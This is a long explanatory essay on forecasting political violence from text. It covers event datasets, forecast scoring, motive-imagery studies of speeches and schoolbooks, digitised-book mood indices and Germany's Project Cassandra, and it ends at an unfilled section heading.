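# Language Models Reading Cultural Texts for Early Signs of Political Violence

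## Political violence, text corpora and what a forecast must do

Defence and foreign ministries need to know which peaceful countries may turn violent in the next few years. This work is called conflict early warning, and it usually draws on records of past fighting, economic statistics and intelligence reports. Some governments and researchers have turned to a society's novels, plays, newspapers, social media posts and leaders' speeches. They reason that hostility between groups shows in language before it shows in casualty figures. Germany's defence ministry has worked with literary scholars on one such attempt, the Global Ethic Institute's *Project Cassandra*, whose team has searched literary texts since 2017 for signs of violent conflict three to five years ahead.

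An early warning is a forecast of violence that arrives soon enough for someone to act on it. The lead time is the interval between the warning and the event, and how long it must be depends on the remedy. A mediator can fly out within days, but programmes for schooling, jobs or poverty relief take years to have any effect. The European Union therefore pairs these programmes with a statistical model that estimates risk one to four years ahead. It also runs a separate scan of political developments over the coming six months. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes both.

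### What counts as political violence

Political violence is organised or collective violence with a political aim, including civil wars, insurgencies, massacres, coups and violent riots. Forecasters need something they can count, so they rely on event data, which are dated records of violent or political events. The two most important suppliers are the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, and Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), an independent monitoring organisation.

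UCDP sorts deadly violence by who attacks whom. A state-based armed conflict requires a stated dispute over government or territory, a government on at least one side, and at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. With 1,000 or more such deaths in a year, it counts as a war. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups, none of them a government. The threshold is again 25 deaths, but the groups need no political dispute, so the data include fighting between Mexican drug cartels. One-sided violence means that a government or a formally organised group deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a year. Riots fit none of these categories well, so *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) added a separate UCDP category for protests in which loosely organised civilians challenge the state, with a minimum of 25 casualties a year.

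ACLED uses a broader definition, counting any use of force by a group with a political purpose or distinct political effects, even if no one dies. Its researchers work from sources in more than 75 languages and publish new data every week, covering battles, bombings, abductions and mob attacks as well as peaceful protests. If a crowd burns down a governor's office without killing anyone, ACLED will record the event and UCDP won't, so a forecast of "violence" there would be right according to ACLED and wrong according to UCDP. Sources also disagree about whether criminal violence counts as political violence. ACLED's *Core Methodology* excludes ordinary crime, while *Political violence in democracies* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Peace Research*, includes criminal violence.

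Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since its series began in 1946. Thirteen of these were wars, and organised violence of every kind killed about 244,600 people that year. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries, so most countries had none.

Onset is the start of violence in a place that was at peace. This definition doesn't specify how long the peace must have lasted. The *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) uses several thresholds, flagging conflicts that restart after more than one, two, three, five, ten or twenty quiet years. The dataset also has separate files for conflicts and countries, and a new insurgency in a country that is already fighting another one counts as an onset in the conflict file but not in the main country file.

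Researchers also choose how many deaths count as an onset. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use the lowest possible threshold, one conflict death in a month. Their public site, conflictforecast.org, has one forecast at that threshold and another at 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, which is 20 deaths in a country of 40 million (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, 2024).

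### Why new wars are harder to forecast than old ones

Violence already under way is easy to forecast because it usually continues. Recent fighting tends to be the strongest predictor of more fighting, so the EU's index, which ranks countries by their probability of violence, puts countries at war at the top. These include Yemen, whose war diplomats already knew about.

Mueller and Rauh measured how quickly this easy signal fades. Using UCDP's monthly death records for 190 countries, they plotted the chance that killing resumes against the time since the last death. The chance is close to 40 per cent right after the fighting stops, but it averages 0.5 per cent beyond two quiet years and about 0.2 per cent beyond ten. Almost 90 per cent of all onsets come within two years of an earlier conflict. Scholars call this cycle the conflict trap. Mueller and Rauh use "hard problem" for outbreaks in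 countries without a recent history of violence, which in practice means ten quiet years. Their threshold of one death probably inflates the 90 per cent somewhat, because a single quiet month in a long insurgency produces a new "onset" as soon as the killing resumes, and some of these cases must be pauses in one war.

Mueller and Rauh's data contain 2,112 onsets, of which at most a little over two hundred followed more than two years of quiet, so a statistical model has few such cases to learn from. Finer data do not obviously solve this problem. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi and colleagues, 2019) applied a range of machine learning methods to two decades of detailed local violence records for Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of yearly risk factors. The models reliably found the lasting hot spots but did poorly on new outbreaks and escalations. According to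 EUISS, the risk factors in the EU's index, such as poverty and inequality, come from research on the civil wars that occupied Western scholars in the 1990s and 2000s, and are much less suited to predicting a great power's decision to invade its neighbour.

The National (2023), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that forecasters were getting much better at predicting where conflict would erupt but still struggled to predict when. Factors such as infant mortality or the level of democracy change slowly, so a country can look fragile for decades without any sign of which year conflict will start. Text appeals to forecasters mainly because it changes all the time.

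### Four kinds of text

Every kind of text comes from some people and not from others, and reaches the analyst at its own speed.

A cultural corpus is a collection of novels, plays, songs, films and schoolbooks that researchers assemble for analysis. A small number of writers produce these works, and publishers, ministries and censors decide which ones the public sees. People who cannot write, or whose language has no book trade, are largely absent. Researchers can recover a little of what is missing from reception data, such as reviews, prizes, bans or the exile of a work's author.

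Books also respond slowly to events. *Books Average Previous Decade of Economic Misery* (Bentley, Acerbi and colleagues, 2014) compared the balance of joy and sadness words in millions of scanned English-language books with the American "misery index", the sum of inflation and unemployment. From 1929 to 2000 the mood of the books followed the index closely (a correlation of 0.79), but it best matched the index's average over the previous eleven years. German books gave a similar window of ten years. Fiction on its own showed no significant link. The study examined economic hardship, not violence, and a single novelist may respond much faster than the average of many books. Still, anyone using books to forecast the next five years has to consider the possibility that they mostly reflect the previous ten.

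Journalists and editors write the news, and it appears within hours. For conflictforecast.org, Mueller and colleagues estimate topics from about 5.1 million articles. About seven in ten come from one service, BBC Monitor, and the rest come from the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and LatinNews. They acknowledge that censorship distorts reporting in some countries, though they found no obvious failure of their model as a result.

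News coverage is also uneven. For each of 22 countries, Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, divided the number of English-language news articles by the number of events that ACLED recorded there, and got 0.29 articles per event for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. The true gap is probably wider, since ACLED's researchers depend partly on news reports and miss more events where there are few reporters. If a massacre goes unreported, it is missing from both the text that should have warned of it and the record used to check the forecast, so a forecast of "no violence" is scored as correct.

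Social media posts are in users' own words and are available within minutes. But they leave out people without a phone or a connection, people too frightened to post, and whole regions when a government shuts the network down. Some posts also come from automated accounts and paid propagandists, whom an analyst may mistake for the public.

Official speech, such as addresses, decrees and state broadcasts, comes from leaders and their staff, usually on the day itself. It leaves out the population entirely, and the speakers have reasons to mislead. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, advises analysts to look for acts that an announcement cannot fake, such as a troop movement. He also reports that, in a database of international crises since 1945, those that opened with violence escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war about 61 per cent of the time. The rate was about 23 per cent for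 crises that opened with verbal, political or economic acts, compared with 19 per cent for those that opened with mobilisations and other non-violent military moves. Hostile words therefore deserve some attention, at least once a dispute has become a crisis.

### From corpus to action

Turning texts into a decision takes several steps, and each can fail. Analysts reduce a corpus to a signal, a number or label that varies over time, such as the monthly share of articles about troop movements. They use the signal to forecast the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, then test the forecast against events. If it holds up, it can serve as a warning to someone with the power to act, who may or may not do so. This last step, acting on the warning, is often the weakest. EUISS reports that in the EU's system, senior managers choose ten countries from a list of 20 at risk, but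 the delegations in those countries usually get no extra money and have no binding duty to follow the recommendations.

Language models mainly affect the step from corpus to signal. The oldest method for this step is to count the words on a chosen list, as Bentley's team did. A topic model sorts the words of many documents into recurring themes, or topics, and measures each one's share. Each topic is a set of probabilities over words, so a topic on economics gives high probabilities to "inflation" and "investment". Mueller and colleagues reduce their millions of articles to 15 topics in this way. Both methods mostly ignore word order, so they miss much of the meaning. An invented line from a war novel might read, "They will welcome us with flowers, said the sergeant, and handed out the cartridges." Counting happy words would score this line as positive because it contains "welcome" and "flowers".

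A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable values, which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. To predict well, it has to capture grammar, many facts about the world and much of how context changes meaning. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a researcher can give it the whole chapter and ask whether the sergeant believes what he says, or whether the narrator presents the neighbouring people as a threat. The scholars of Project Cassandra say their reading differs from pattern recognition partly in how it handles ambiguity and allusion. LLMs come much closer than word counts to handling these as a human reader does.

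LLMs add a complication because they have parametric knowledge, meaning what they learned in training as opposed to what the researcher gives them to read. When Nemkova gave two models only a country's name and a period, they still produced forecasts. A model that rates a Yemeni novel as ominous may be responding to the novel or to what it already knows about Yemen.

### How to score a forecast

The base rate is how often an event occurs among the cases examined, so it depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Rao points out that war almost never occurs among all pairs of countries in a given year, but 17 per cent of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. A forecast of a 10 per cent risk of war is therefore above the first base rate and below the second.

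A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be useful. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, included several baselines. One always predicted zero deaths, another repeated the last observed figure, and another used a country's past twelve months as its range of possible outcomes.

For yes-or-no forecasts, the usual measures are precision, the share of warnings that come true, and recall, the share of events that the forecaster warned of. Suppose a ministry issues ten warnings in a year, four of them come true, and eight conflicts break out. Precision is 4/10, or 0.4, and recall is 4/8, or 0.5. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for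 very low precision.

An F1 score still has to be compared with a baseline. Nemkova tested forecasts of escalation, meaning a rise in deaths to more than 130 per cent of the recent level, in countries that were mostly in conflict already. In the seven countries with the least news coverage, escalation followed in 53 of 210 cases. Always predicting "yes" for these cases gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.403. A simple statistical model that used only recent violence had a precision of 0.29, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.400. The F1 scores are practically equal, although only the model distinguished between months. In countries that have been quiet for ten years, where the base rate is 0.2 per cent, always predicting "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.004.

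The choice of which errors to prefer is as much political as technical. The EU's model developers chose to accept more false alarms in order to underestimate fewer risks.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who propose to read texts for signs of war may be claiming that texts reflect tension, that texts cause violence, or that texts predict violence better than other data do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

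The claim that texts reflect tension is the easiest to support. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) finds that weekly counts of conflict-related news for 167 countries, going back to 1902, rise well before wars between states. The paper's explanation is that such wars usually follow a breakdown in bargaining, which reporters cover as it happens. But reporters also cover disputes that end in a settlement, so a rise in news about tension can be accurate even when no war follows.

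To show that texts cause violence, a researcher would have to compare places that a broadcast or a book reached with similar places that it did not. Jürgen Wertheimer, who leads Project Cassandra, holds that literature can reinforce social developments as well as reflect them. Whether he is right matters in practice because some possible responses, such as the counter-narratives the Global Ethic Institute lists, make sense only if stories move people towards violence or away from it.

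However, a cause of war can be a poor predictor of it. Movements in commodity prices are central to economists' work on why wars start, yet Mueller and Rauh found that they could not forecast outbreaks well. A good predictor also need not be a cause. Some of the useful text signals in their work were topics such as trade and business, which go with lower risk. Articles on these topics are more plausibly a by-product of normal life than a cause of peace, and their disappearance is a symptom of disruption to normal life.

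A ministry that pays for a warning system wants better predictions. To show that a body of text improves them, researchers have to forecast the same onsets of violence with and without the text and compare the results. Mueller and Rauh did this with newspapers and report a gain in the hard cases, where past violence is least useful for prediction. To test novels this way, researchers would have to include newspapers in the forecast that leaves the novels out.

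## Themes in schoolbooks, speeches and digitised books before wars

In the 1950s psychologists began to score written texts for the motives behind them. Two Americans, David McClelland and David Winter, applied the method outside the laboratory, to schoolbooks, popular songs and state papers. They argued that a country is more likely to turn to dictatorship or war when its texts are often about power and rarely about friendship.

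### Scoring motives by hand

Motive imagery is any passage in which a person, group or country wishes, feels, intends or does something that expresses a given motive. To develop the categories, psychologists aroused a motive in one group of volunteers but not in another, then asked both to write short stories about the same pictures. Themes that appeared more often in the first group's stories became scoring rules. Winter later merged the rules for three motives into one manual that works on any continuous text. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words* (Schultheiss, 2013) lists the manual's categories.

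A coder marks power imagery where someone acts forcefully, controls or manipulates others, tries to persuade them, gives unsolicited help or advice, seeks fame or prestige, or stirs strong feelings in others. Achievement imagery covers praise for a goal or performance, winning and competing, distress at failure, and unique accomplishments. Affiliation imagery covers warm feelings within a relationship, sadness over a broken one and the wish to mend it, friendly company, and care for others.

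Suppose a head of government gives this (invented) speech:

> Our ministers have warned the neighbouring government that its boats must leave the strait. We will not let the world forget who we are. Our engineers have built the finest harbour on this coast. We grieve for the friendship that once joined our two peoples and hope to restore it.

The warning about the boats is power imagery because one side is trying to control the other. The second sentence also counts as power because it shows concern with prestige. "The finest harbour" is achievement imagery, and the grief over a lost friendship, with the hope of restoring it, is affiliation imagery. The passage has 50 words, so its two power images give a rate of 2 ÷ 50 × 1,000 = 40 per 1,000 words. Achievement and affiliation score 20 each. In a text this short, adding or removing one image changes a rate by 20, so researchers prefer long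 documents or many of them.

Power images are usually more common than affiliation images, so Winter converts each rate into a standard score, the number of standard deviations by which a text lies above or below its set's average. He then subtracts the affiliation score from the power score. A positive result means that power outweighs affiliation by more than usual for that set.

Coders practise on stories that experts have already scored, and they usually have to agree with the experts more than 85 per cent of the time before they start on new material. Two coders then score the same texts independently. Scoring the stories of a hundred volunteers this way takes more than 80 hours. High agreement shows that the two coders apply the rules alike, but not that the rules capture anything dangerous. For example, a government that sends its neighbour unrequested flood relief also gets a power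 score.

### Schoolbooks and dictatorships

McClelland (1961), in *The Achieving Society*, scored stories from children's readers, the books used to teach reading, in use around 1925 and 1950. He assumed that such stories reveal the motives of the adults who choose them. His main claim, about prosperity, was that countries whose readers were rich in achievement imagery went on to increase their electricity output faster than their starting level predicted. In the introduction to the 1976 edition he gave the correlation as .43 for the 1950s. Winter had since recalculated it for 1950 to 1967 and got .39 across 40 countries, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in growth.

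McClelland also compared the readers with forms of government. In eleven of the twelve cases he classed as totalitarian, all except Portugal, the readers scored above average for power and below average for affiliation. Only nine of the 51 other cases showed this pattern. He concluded that a strong desire to control others, unchecked by friendly interest in them, was something like a psychological precondition for authoritarian rule. He left out Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland because he thought a foreign power had imposed their regimes. Their readers did not show the pattern, so including them would make the count eleven out of fifteen.

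Five of the twelve cases could not have served as early warnings because the regimes were already in power when pupils were using these books, and dictatorships choose their schoolbooks. These are Soviet Russia (counted twice because it appears in both samples), Franco's Spain, Perón's Argentina and Portugal. Germany and Japan around 1925, and Iraq and Pakistan around 1950, are better evidence because their regimes changed afterwards.

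The power score was also unreliable. When McClelland split each country's stories into two halves, their power scores correlated at only .24, and at .19 after he corrected for story length, which is too low to rule out chance. His coders agreed well with one another, so the problem was the small samples. Another handful of stories from the same country and year could have produced a different score.

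After finding the same pattern in German school readers from around 1950 as in those from 1925, he made one testable forecast, that Germany would return to some kind of totalitarian government as soon as it got the chance. West Germany remained a democracy, and so has reunified Germany.

Critics objected that something else, such as education or population, might explain both the imagery and the growth. McClelland agreed in 1976 that he should have analysed several variables together, and he called the omission one of the biggest weaknesses in the book. By then Kenneth Southwood had assembled the necessary data for a thesis on the sources of collective political violence, with 22 variables for each country in the 1950 sample. Five came from McClelland's scoring of the readers, including the need for power, and the rest included literacy, union membership and competition between parties.

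McClelland used Southwood's figures to defend his claim about growth, but his analysis doesn't support a claim about violence. Achievement imagery still predicted growth after he added four other variables to the equation, though only just (t = 2.13, p < .05, meaning chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty). He also warned that any large table of correlations contains some flukes. Twenty-two variables make 231 pairs, so about a dozen would pass the same test even if none were related.

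McClelland made that claim in *Power: The Inner Experience* (1975), for which he scored popular books, plays and songs from England and the United States. Schultheiss (2008), in *Implicit motives*, describes the cycle McClelland believed he had found. When the needs for power and affiliation are both high, a country passes social reforms, which satisfy the need for affiliation and so reduce it. With the need for power still high and the need for affiliation now low, the country goes to war. War satisfies the need for power, while its dangers revive the need for affiliation, and peace follows until the need for power recovers. A cycle like this can fit almost any sequence of wars unless someone fixes the dates in advance, and Winter's tests were stricter.

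### Royal speeches and nine pairs of crises

At the start of each session of the British Parliament, the monarch reads a speech that ministers have written. Winter scored these speeches from 1603 to 1988 for power and affiliation imagery. He compared the years in which Britain entered a war with the years in which it did not, and also looked at the five years before each. Power imagery clearly outweighed affiliation imagery one year before Britain went to war. Power imagery was lower in years when Britain ended a war than in years when it kept fighting.

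This is Winter's best design, because the series includes peace as well as war and he did not pick the years. A year's lead would give a mediator plenty of time. But ministers who expect a war, or are already preparing for one, will probably talk more about power, so a speech given before the war can still come after the decision to fight.

Winter's second comparison covers days and weeks. He scored the messages between the British and German governments in July 1914, and those between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1914, power minus affiliation rose from −8.3 early in the crisis to +3.3 late in it, on a scale where ten points are one standard deviation. In 1962 it fell from +10.7 to −10.5. The Cuban crisis therefore began with far more threatening language than the 1914 crisis, and an analyst who had only the early messages would have wrongly ranked it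 as the more likely to end in war.

He then matched crises that ended in war or armed intervention with similar ones that did not. The table gives the difference in power minus affiliation between the two crises in each pair, in standard deviations. A positive number supports Winter's theory.

| War or intervention | Peaceful counterpart | Difference | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican–American War | Oregon boundary dispute | +0.92 | p = .025 |
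| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | +0.05 | not significant |
| First World War | European crises, 1909–1912 | +0.97 | p = .018 |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | +0.46 | p = .016 |
| United States and Japan, 1941 | United States and Japan, 1939 | −1.16 | p = .067 |
| United States in Vietnam | Indochina | +0.48 | p = .11 |
| Soviet Union in Hungary | Soviet Union in Poland | +2.21 | p < .001 |
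| Bay of Pigs | Cuban missile crisis | +0.62 | not significant |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | +0.05 | not significant |

For all nine pairs together, Winter reports F = 33.37. F compares the variation between war crises and peaceful ones with the variation within each group, and chance would produce a value this high less than one time in a thousand. Texts from the war crises had more power imagery and less affiliation imagery, while achievement imagery did not clearly differ. They also had more responsibility imagery, such as talk of duty and moral standards, so this kind of language is no sign that a government will avoid war.

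Only four of the nine pairs are significant on their own, and in two others the difference is almost zero. The F test probably overstates the evidence because it seems to treat every document as independent (a test within a single pair would otherwise be impossible), although there were only eighteen crises. A cruder check is that eight of the nine differences are positive. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, eight or more would be positive about 2 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence of a real tendency, but it is little help in judging any particular crisis.

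The exception is the pair from 1939 and 1941, which a forecaster would most want to get right. The 1941 documents contain much less power relative to affiliation than those of 1939, and the gap is larger than any of the positive ones except Hungary's. Japan was still negotiating in Washington while its fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor, and a government planning a surprise attack has reason to sound friendly.

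### Four uprisings on one avenue

Most of Winter's crises were disputes between governments, whereas early warning is mainly about violence inside countries. Maguire and Konrath (2014), in *Revolutions, Coups, and Clashes*, applied his manual to four attempts to change the government of the Philippines, all centred on the same avenue in Manila. Crowds helped drive out a president in 1986 and again in January 2001. A protest in 2008 failed. Only the uprising of April and May 2001 was deadly. Supporters of the president ousted that January marched on the palace, and 8 people were killed and 113 injured.

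Maguire and Konrath collected about 280 speeches and statements, removed the names and dates, and scored the texts for power, affiliation and achievement imagery. A second coder, who knew nothing of the hypotheses or of Philippine history, rescored 60 of them and agreed closely (α = .96 for power and affiliation, .86 for achievement, where 1 is perfect). Power imagery averaged 28.6 per 1,000 words in the deadly uprising. It averaged 19.6 in 1986, when the government sent tanks against the crowd, 13.1 in January 2001 and 7.7 in 2008. Affiliation imagery was lowest in the deadly uprising (3.1) and highest in January 2001 (9.0).

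The order is what Winter would predict, but there is only one violent case. Maguire and Konrath calculate that each additional power image per 1,000 words raises the odds of a violent outcome by 8 per cent, but they count the 61 texts from one uprising as 61 violent outcomes. The collection runs to 14 May, so some of those texts date from after the storming of the palace on 1 May and may describe the violence rather than foreshadow it.

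Changes during a crisis would be more useful as a warning. In the three peaceful uprisings, power imagery fell as the crisis went on (r = −.25). In the deadly uprising it rose slightly (r = .19), but by too little to rule out chance.

The sources also differed. Newspapers supplied 77 per cent of the texts for the deadly uprising, compared with 49 to 57 per cent for the others, partly because one of its leaders had removed more than two years of speeches from her website. The difference matters because Winter had earlier found that newspapers quote selectively, making a politician they oppose appear hungrier for power than the full speech would suggest. *Enhancement of Enemy's Power Motivation as a Dynamic of Escalation in Conflict* reports this pattern in coverage of the American presidential debates of 1960 and 1980, and of Abraham Lincoln and Jefferson Davis in 1861. Maguire and Konrath's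 results held after a statistical control for newspaper sources, but that control does not distinguish hostile papers from friendly ones.

### Hindsight, small numbers and whose words they are

Winter knew how every crisis had ended when he chose his pairs, and how the crises are paired affects the result. In his earlier study, the Cuban missile crisis was the peaceful counterpart of July 1914. In the nine pairs, it is matched with the Bay of Pigs, and the difference between them is not significant. Ruling out this kind of hindsight requires forecasts recorded before the event, and none of these studies has them.

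Winter has partial answers. The royal speeches involve no choice of cases. Another comparison uses a single leader, President James Polk, who was handling the Oregon and Mexican disputes at the same time. His diary entries about Mexico contain significantly more power imagery than those about Oregon. Differences in style between presidents cannot explain this contrast, though the two disputes differed in many other ways.

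Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who reads what. Langner and Winter (2001), in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, began with government documents from four crises, two of which ended in war. Concessions were more common in documents with more affiliation imagery and less common in those with more power imagery. In the laboratory, volunteers then answered a diplomatic letter. The letter's imagery and concessions influenced their replies, and the scores of those replies matched the policies the volunteers chose. This is the best evidence that motive imagery can contribute to a conflict rather than just reflect it, although the volunteers, unlike a cabinet, risked nothing by their answers.

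Winter's explanation is a loop, shown in the diagram *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process*. Country A uses more power imagery. Country B exaggerates it, feels threatened and responds with more of its own, which A exaggerates in turn. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) tested whether rivals exaggerate each other's power imagery. British and German newspapers and diplomatic reports in 1914 increasingly overstated the power imagery in the other side's statements and understated it in their own side's. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did neither. If the 1914 pattern holds more widely, the gap between what a rival said and what the home press reported might be a better signal than either text alone, but two crises are too few to tell.

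The shortage of cases has eased. *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools 24 studies that compared documents from more and less intense conflicts. Power imagery was 0.55 standard deviations higher in the more intense conflicts (p = .004), and this result held up after checks for unusual samples and publication bias. Affiliation imagery was 0.19 standard deviations lower (p = .304), and this difference depended heavily on a few samples. The findings support the theory's claim about power but leave its claim about affiliation in doubt.

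A difference of 0.55 is moderate. If the scores follow bell curves, a document from a violent crisis will have more power imagery than one from a peaceful crisis about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. An analyst might flag every document whose score is closer to the violent average than to the peaceful one. At Rao's base rate of 17 per cent for crises that become full-scale wars, roughly 24 of every 100 flagged documents would then come from crises that ended in war. A single speech is therefore weak evidence, though averaging many documents from each crisis might improve the results.

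It is unclear whose motives these texts reflect. McClelland argued that they reflect the average motives of a society's members, because people with a strong achievement motive do well in business and, similarly, societies with high achievement scores prosper. The parallel is suggestive, but government speechwriters and schoolbook committees are small groups with their own purposes.

Winter doesn't need this assumption. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' announcement of his talk at Columbia University, *A Psychological Theory of War*, described power as a "final common pathway" for personal, institutional and historical causes of war. On this view, a speech need only reflect what the government is about to do, whether it expresses the views of the president, the ministry or the voters. This makes the findings on speeches easier to defend but harder to apply to other texts. Novelists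 don't decide whether a country goes to war, so the evidence from state papers lends little support to schemes that score novels for a defence ministry.

### Mood in millions of digitised books

Hand scoring is too slow for a whole literature, so researchers have long tried to replace it with word lists. The lists did worst on power, the motive that matters most in this field. Schultheiss (2013) reports that Smith's lists correlated with expert coding at .73 to .87 for achievement but at .41 to .73 for power. Word lists can miss a threat like the invented warning about the boats, which contains no word that is threatening in itself. Robert Hogenraad found more power words and fewer affiliation words in documents from escalating crises, both real and fictional, but he did not check his counts against hand scores of the same texts.

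Counting words lets researchers cover far more text than human coders could read. Google has scanned millions of books and publishes how often each word appears in each year's books. Hills, Proto and colleagues (2019), in *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, used these counts to estimate how happy Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy had been since 1820. They took lists of thousands of words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, and averaged the ratings of the words printed each year. The resulting index agrees with European surveys of life satisfaction, which began in the 1970s. It dips during major wars and then recovers.

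To warn of war, an index would have to fall before the war starts, and do so more often than it falls before peaceful years. With only four countries, there are few chances to test this, particularly because the two world wars involved all four. Bentley's team found a decade-long lag between economic hardship and its appearance in books, which also suggests that books reflect events after they happen.

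The mix of scanned books also changes from year to year. Suppose novels average 6.0 on a pleasantness scale and scientific books 5.5. If novels fall from 60 per cent of the books in one year to 40 per cent in a later year, the overall average drops from 5.8 to 5.7, although neither kind of book has become gloomier. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, showed that scientific writing took up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. They also point out that the collection is like a library with one copy of each title, so a book that nobody bought counts as much as a best-seller of the same length.

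Changes in the mix of books have already misled researchers. Bollen and colleagues (2021) found a steep recent rise in phrases typical of distorted, depressive thinking in English, Spanish and German books, and suggested that whole societies were in growing distress. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) replied that Google's collection contains far more fiction after 2000, and that characters in novels use such phrases more often than they appear in textbooks. Hills and colleagues guarded against the problem by repeating their analysis on newspapers and magazines, and on words whose meanings have stayed stable.

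Such checks are hardest to apply in the years that matter most for political violence. From 1933 on, the Nazi government banned authors and drove publishers abroad, so any later change in the mood of German books reflects changes in both what people felt and who could publish. Yearly word counts cannot separate the two, but a list of banned authors directly records the change in who could publish.

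## Project Cassandra: scoring novels for conflict risk

Jürgen Wertheimer runs Project Cassandra from Tübingen in southern Germany. His team set out to read novels, but ended up mostly scoring how governments, critics and prize juries respond to them. Its main evidence is bans, prizes and the exile of authors.

### A letter to the defence minister

In December 2014 Wertheimer wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, about Boko Haram, an Islamist group in northern Nigeria that was attacking schools and burning down libraries. He argued that armed clashes usually follow a war of words, so words could also help to prevent them, and he offered to apply his theories to the German military's foreign deployments. According to *At first I thought, this is crazy* (Oltermann, 2021), a *Guardian* report, the ministry invited Wertheimer to a meeting in spring 2015 and, after two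 years of talks, commissioned a pilot study to show how literary texts could have predicted two conflicts that had already happened, the war in Kosovo and the rise of Boko Haram.

The university declined a formal role, so the project ran through the Global Ethic Institute, which the theologian Hans Küng founded and no faculty controls. In the summer of 2017 Wertheimer hired a few researchers, including Florian Rogge and Isabelle Holz. They filled a room with military maps and books from Nigeria, Algeria and Kosovo.

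### Why a novelist might notice first

Wertheimer argues that in the years before a conflict turns violent, people hold fears and resentments that they would not admit to a pollster and that politicians prefer not to discuss, but that a novelist can give to a character. Wertheimer (2024) adds in *Das Cassandra-Projekt* that writers often know the unwritten rules of their society very well.

The reaction to a book provides a second kind of evidence. A book that sells widely, starts a public quarrel or provokes a ban has probably touched on something that many people feel. In *Literature as a seismograph for crisis*, Wertheimer asks why censors would have persecuted fiction for centuries if it had nothing to do with reality. He also mentions the Ukrainian novelist Yuri Andrukhovych, who received a flood of calls from the West in February 2014, during the protests in Kyiv. The callers asked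 only about far-right extremists and not about the more complicated events on the square. Anyone who wanted to understand Ukraine that month would have learned more from reading him than from relying on those callers.

None of this requires novelists to foresee anything. Wertheimer says a story can contain something its author doesn't suspect, much as a seismograph records a tremor without understanding it. But an early warning system needs tension to appear in fiction sooner than in other sources, and more strongly where violence follows than where it doesn't.

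His favourite examples are weak on that last point. He says Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) exposed weaknesses in the old order that the French Revolution later overthrew. But he also says the novel stirred a whole generation across Europe, so it cannot explain why the revolution happened in France and not in Goethe's own country. Another favourite, *Kassandra* (1983) by the East German novelist Christa Wolf, depicts Troy as a paranoid police state sliding into war, but East Germany collapsed six years later almost without bloodshed.

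*Le projet Cassandra*, the project's French flyer from the Weltethos Institut (Global Ethic Institute), goes further, claiming that whether violence breaks out depends to the highest degree on the stories circulating beforehand. It offers no evidence for this causal claim. The flyer divides texts into "constructive" ones, which register dangers, and "destructive" ones, which build up images of an enemy. An increase in destructive texts is supposed to reveal the potential for violence.

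### From reading books to recording their reception

The team first expected to spend its time in libraries, but there were too many books, in too many languages that nobody on the team could read. It then considered using text mining to scan books for emotive words and map the feelings attached to particular regions or politicians. Rogge told Oltermann that the team rejected this because someone would have had to digitise the books and choose the search terms in advance, whereas the researchers wanted to learn something they didn't already know. Counting words would also have missed irony, ambivalence and metaphor.

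Some of these objections have weakened more than others. Topic models already needed no search terms in 2017, and LLMs now handle a good deal of irony. Wertheimer still argued in 2024 that machines could not easily decode an image such as the "green birds" that stand for martyrs or attackers in Islamic texts. But an LLM's training data very probably includes explanations of this image, because Muslim tradition places the souls of martyrs in green birds and commentators have written about it in many languages. Digitisation is the more lasting obstacle. One of the Algerian novels that interested the team, Amar Mezdad's *Yiwen Wass Deg Tefsut*, is in Kabyle, a Berber language with a small book trade.

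After the researchers gave up on text mining, they turned to data on how novels were received, which they called "literary infrastructure". In Kuwait, for example, novels about the Bidoon, a stateless minority, became more common after 2010, and the authorities censored or banned many of them soon after publication. In 2019 the state cracked down on Bidoon protesters.

The team relied on people in the regions for information about how novels were received. The Nigerian novelist and Nobel laureate Wole Soyinka sent press articles and contacts. Novelists from Algeria, Morocco, Egypt, Israel and France attended hearings in Paris and Madrid, most at their own expense. Rogge skim-read no more than 30 novels during the project, while the team's database grew to 300 books. The scores for many entries must therefore depend on what other people said about the books.

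### Nine indicators, 27 points

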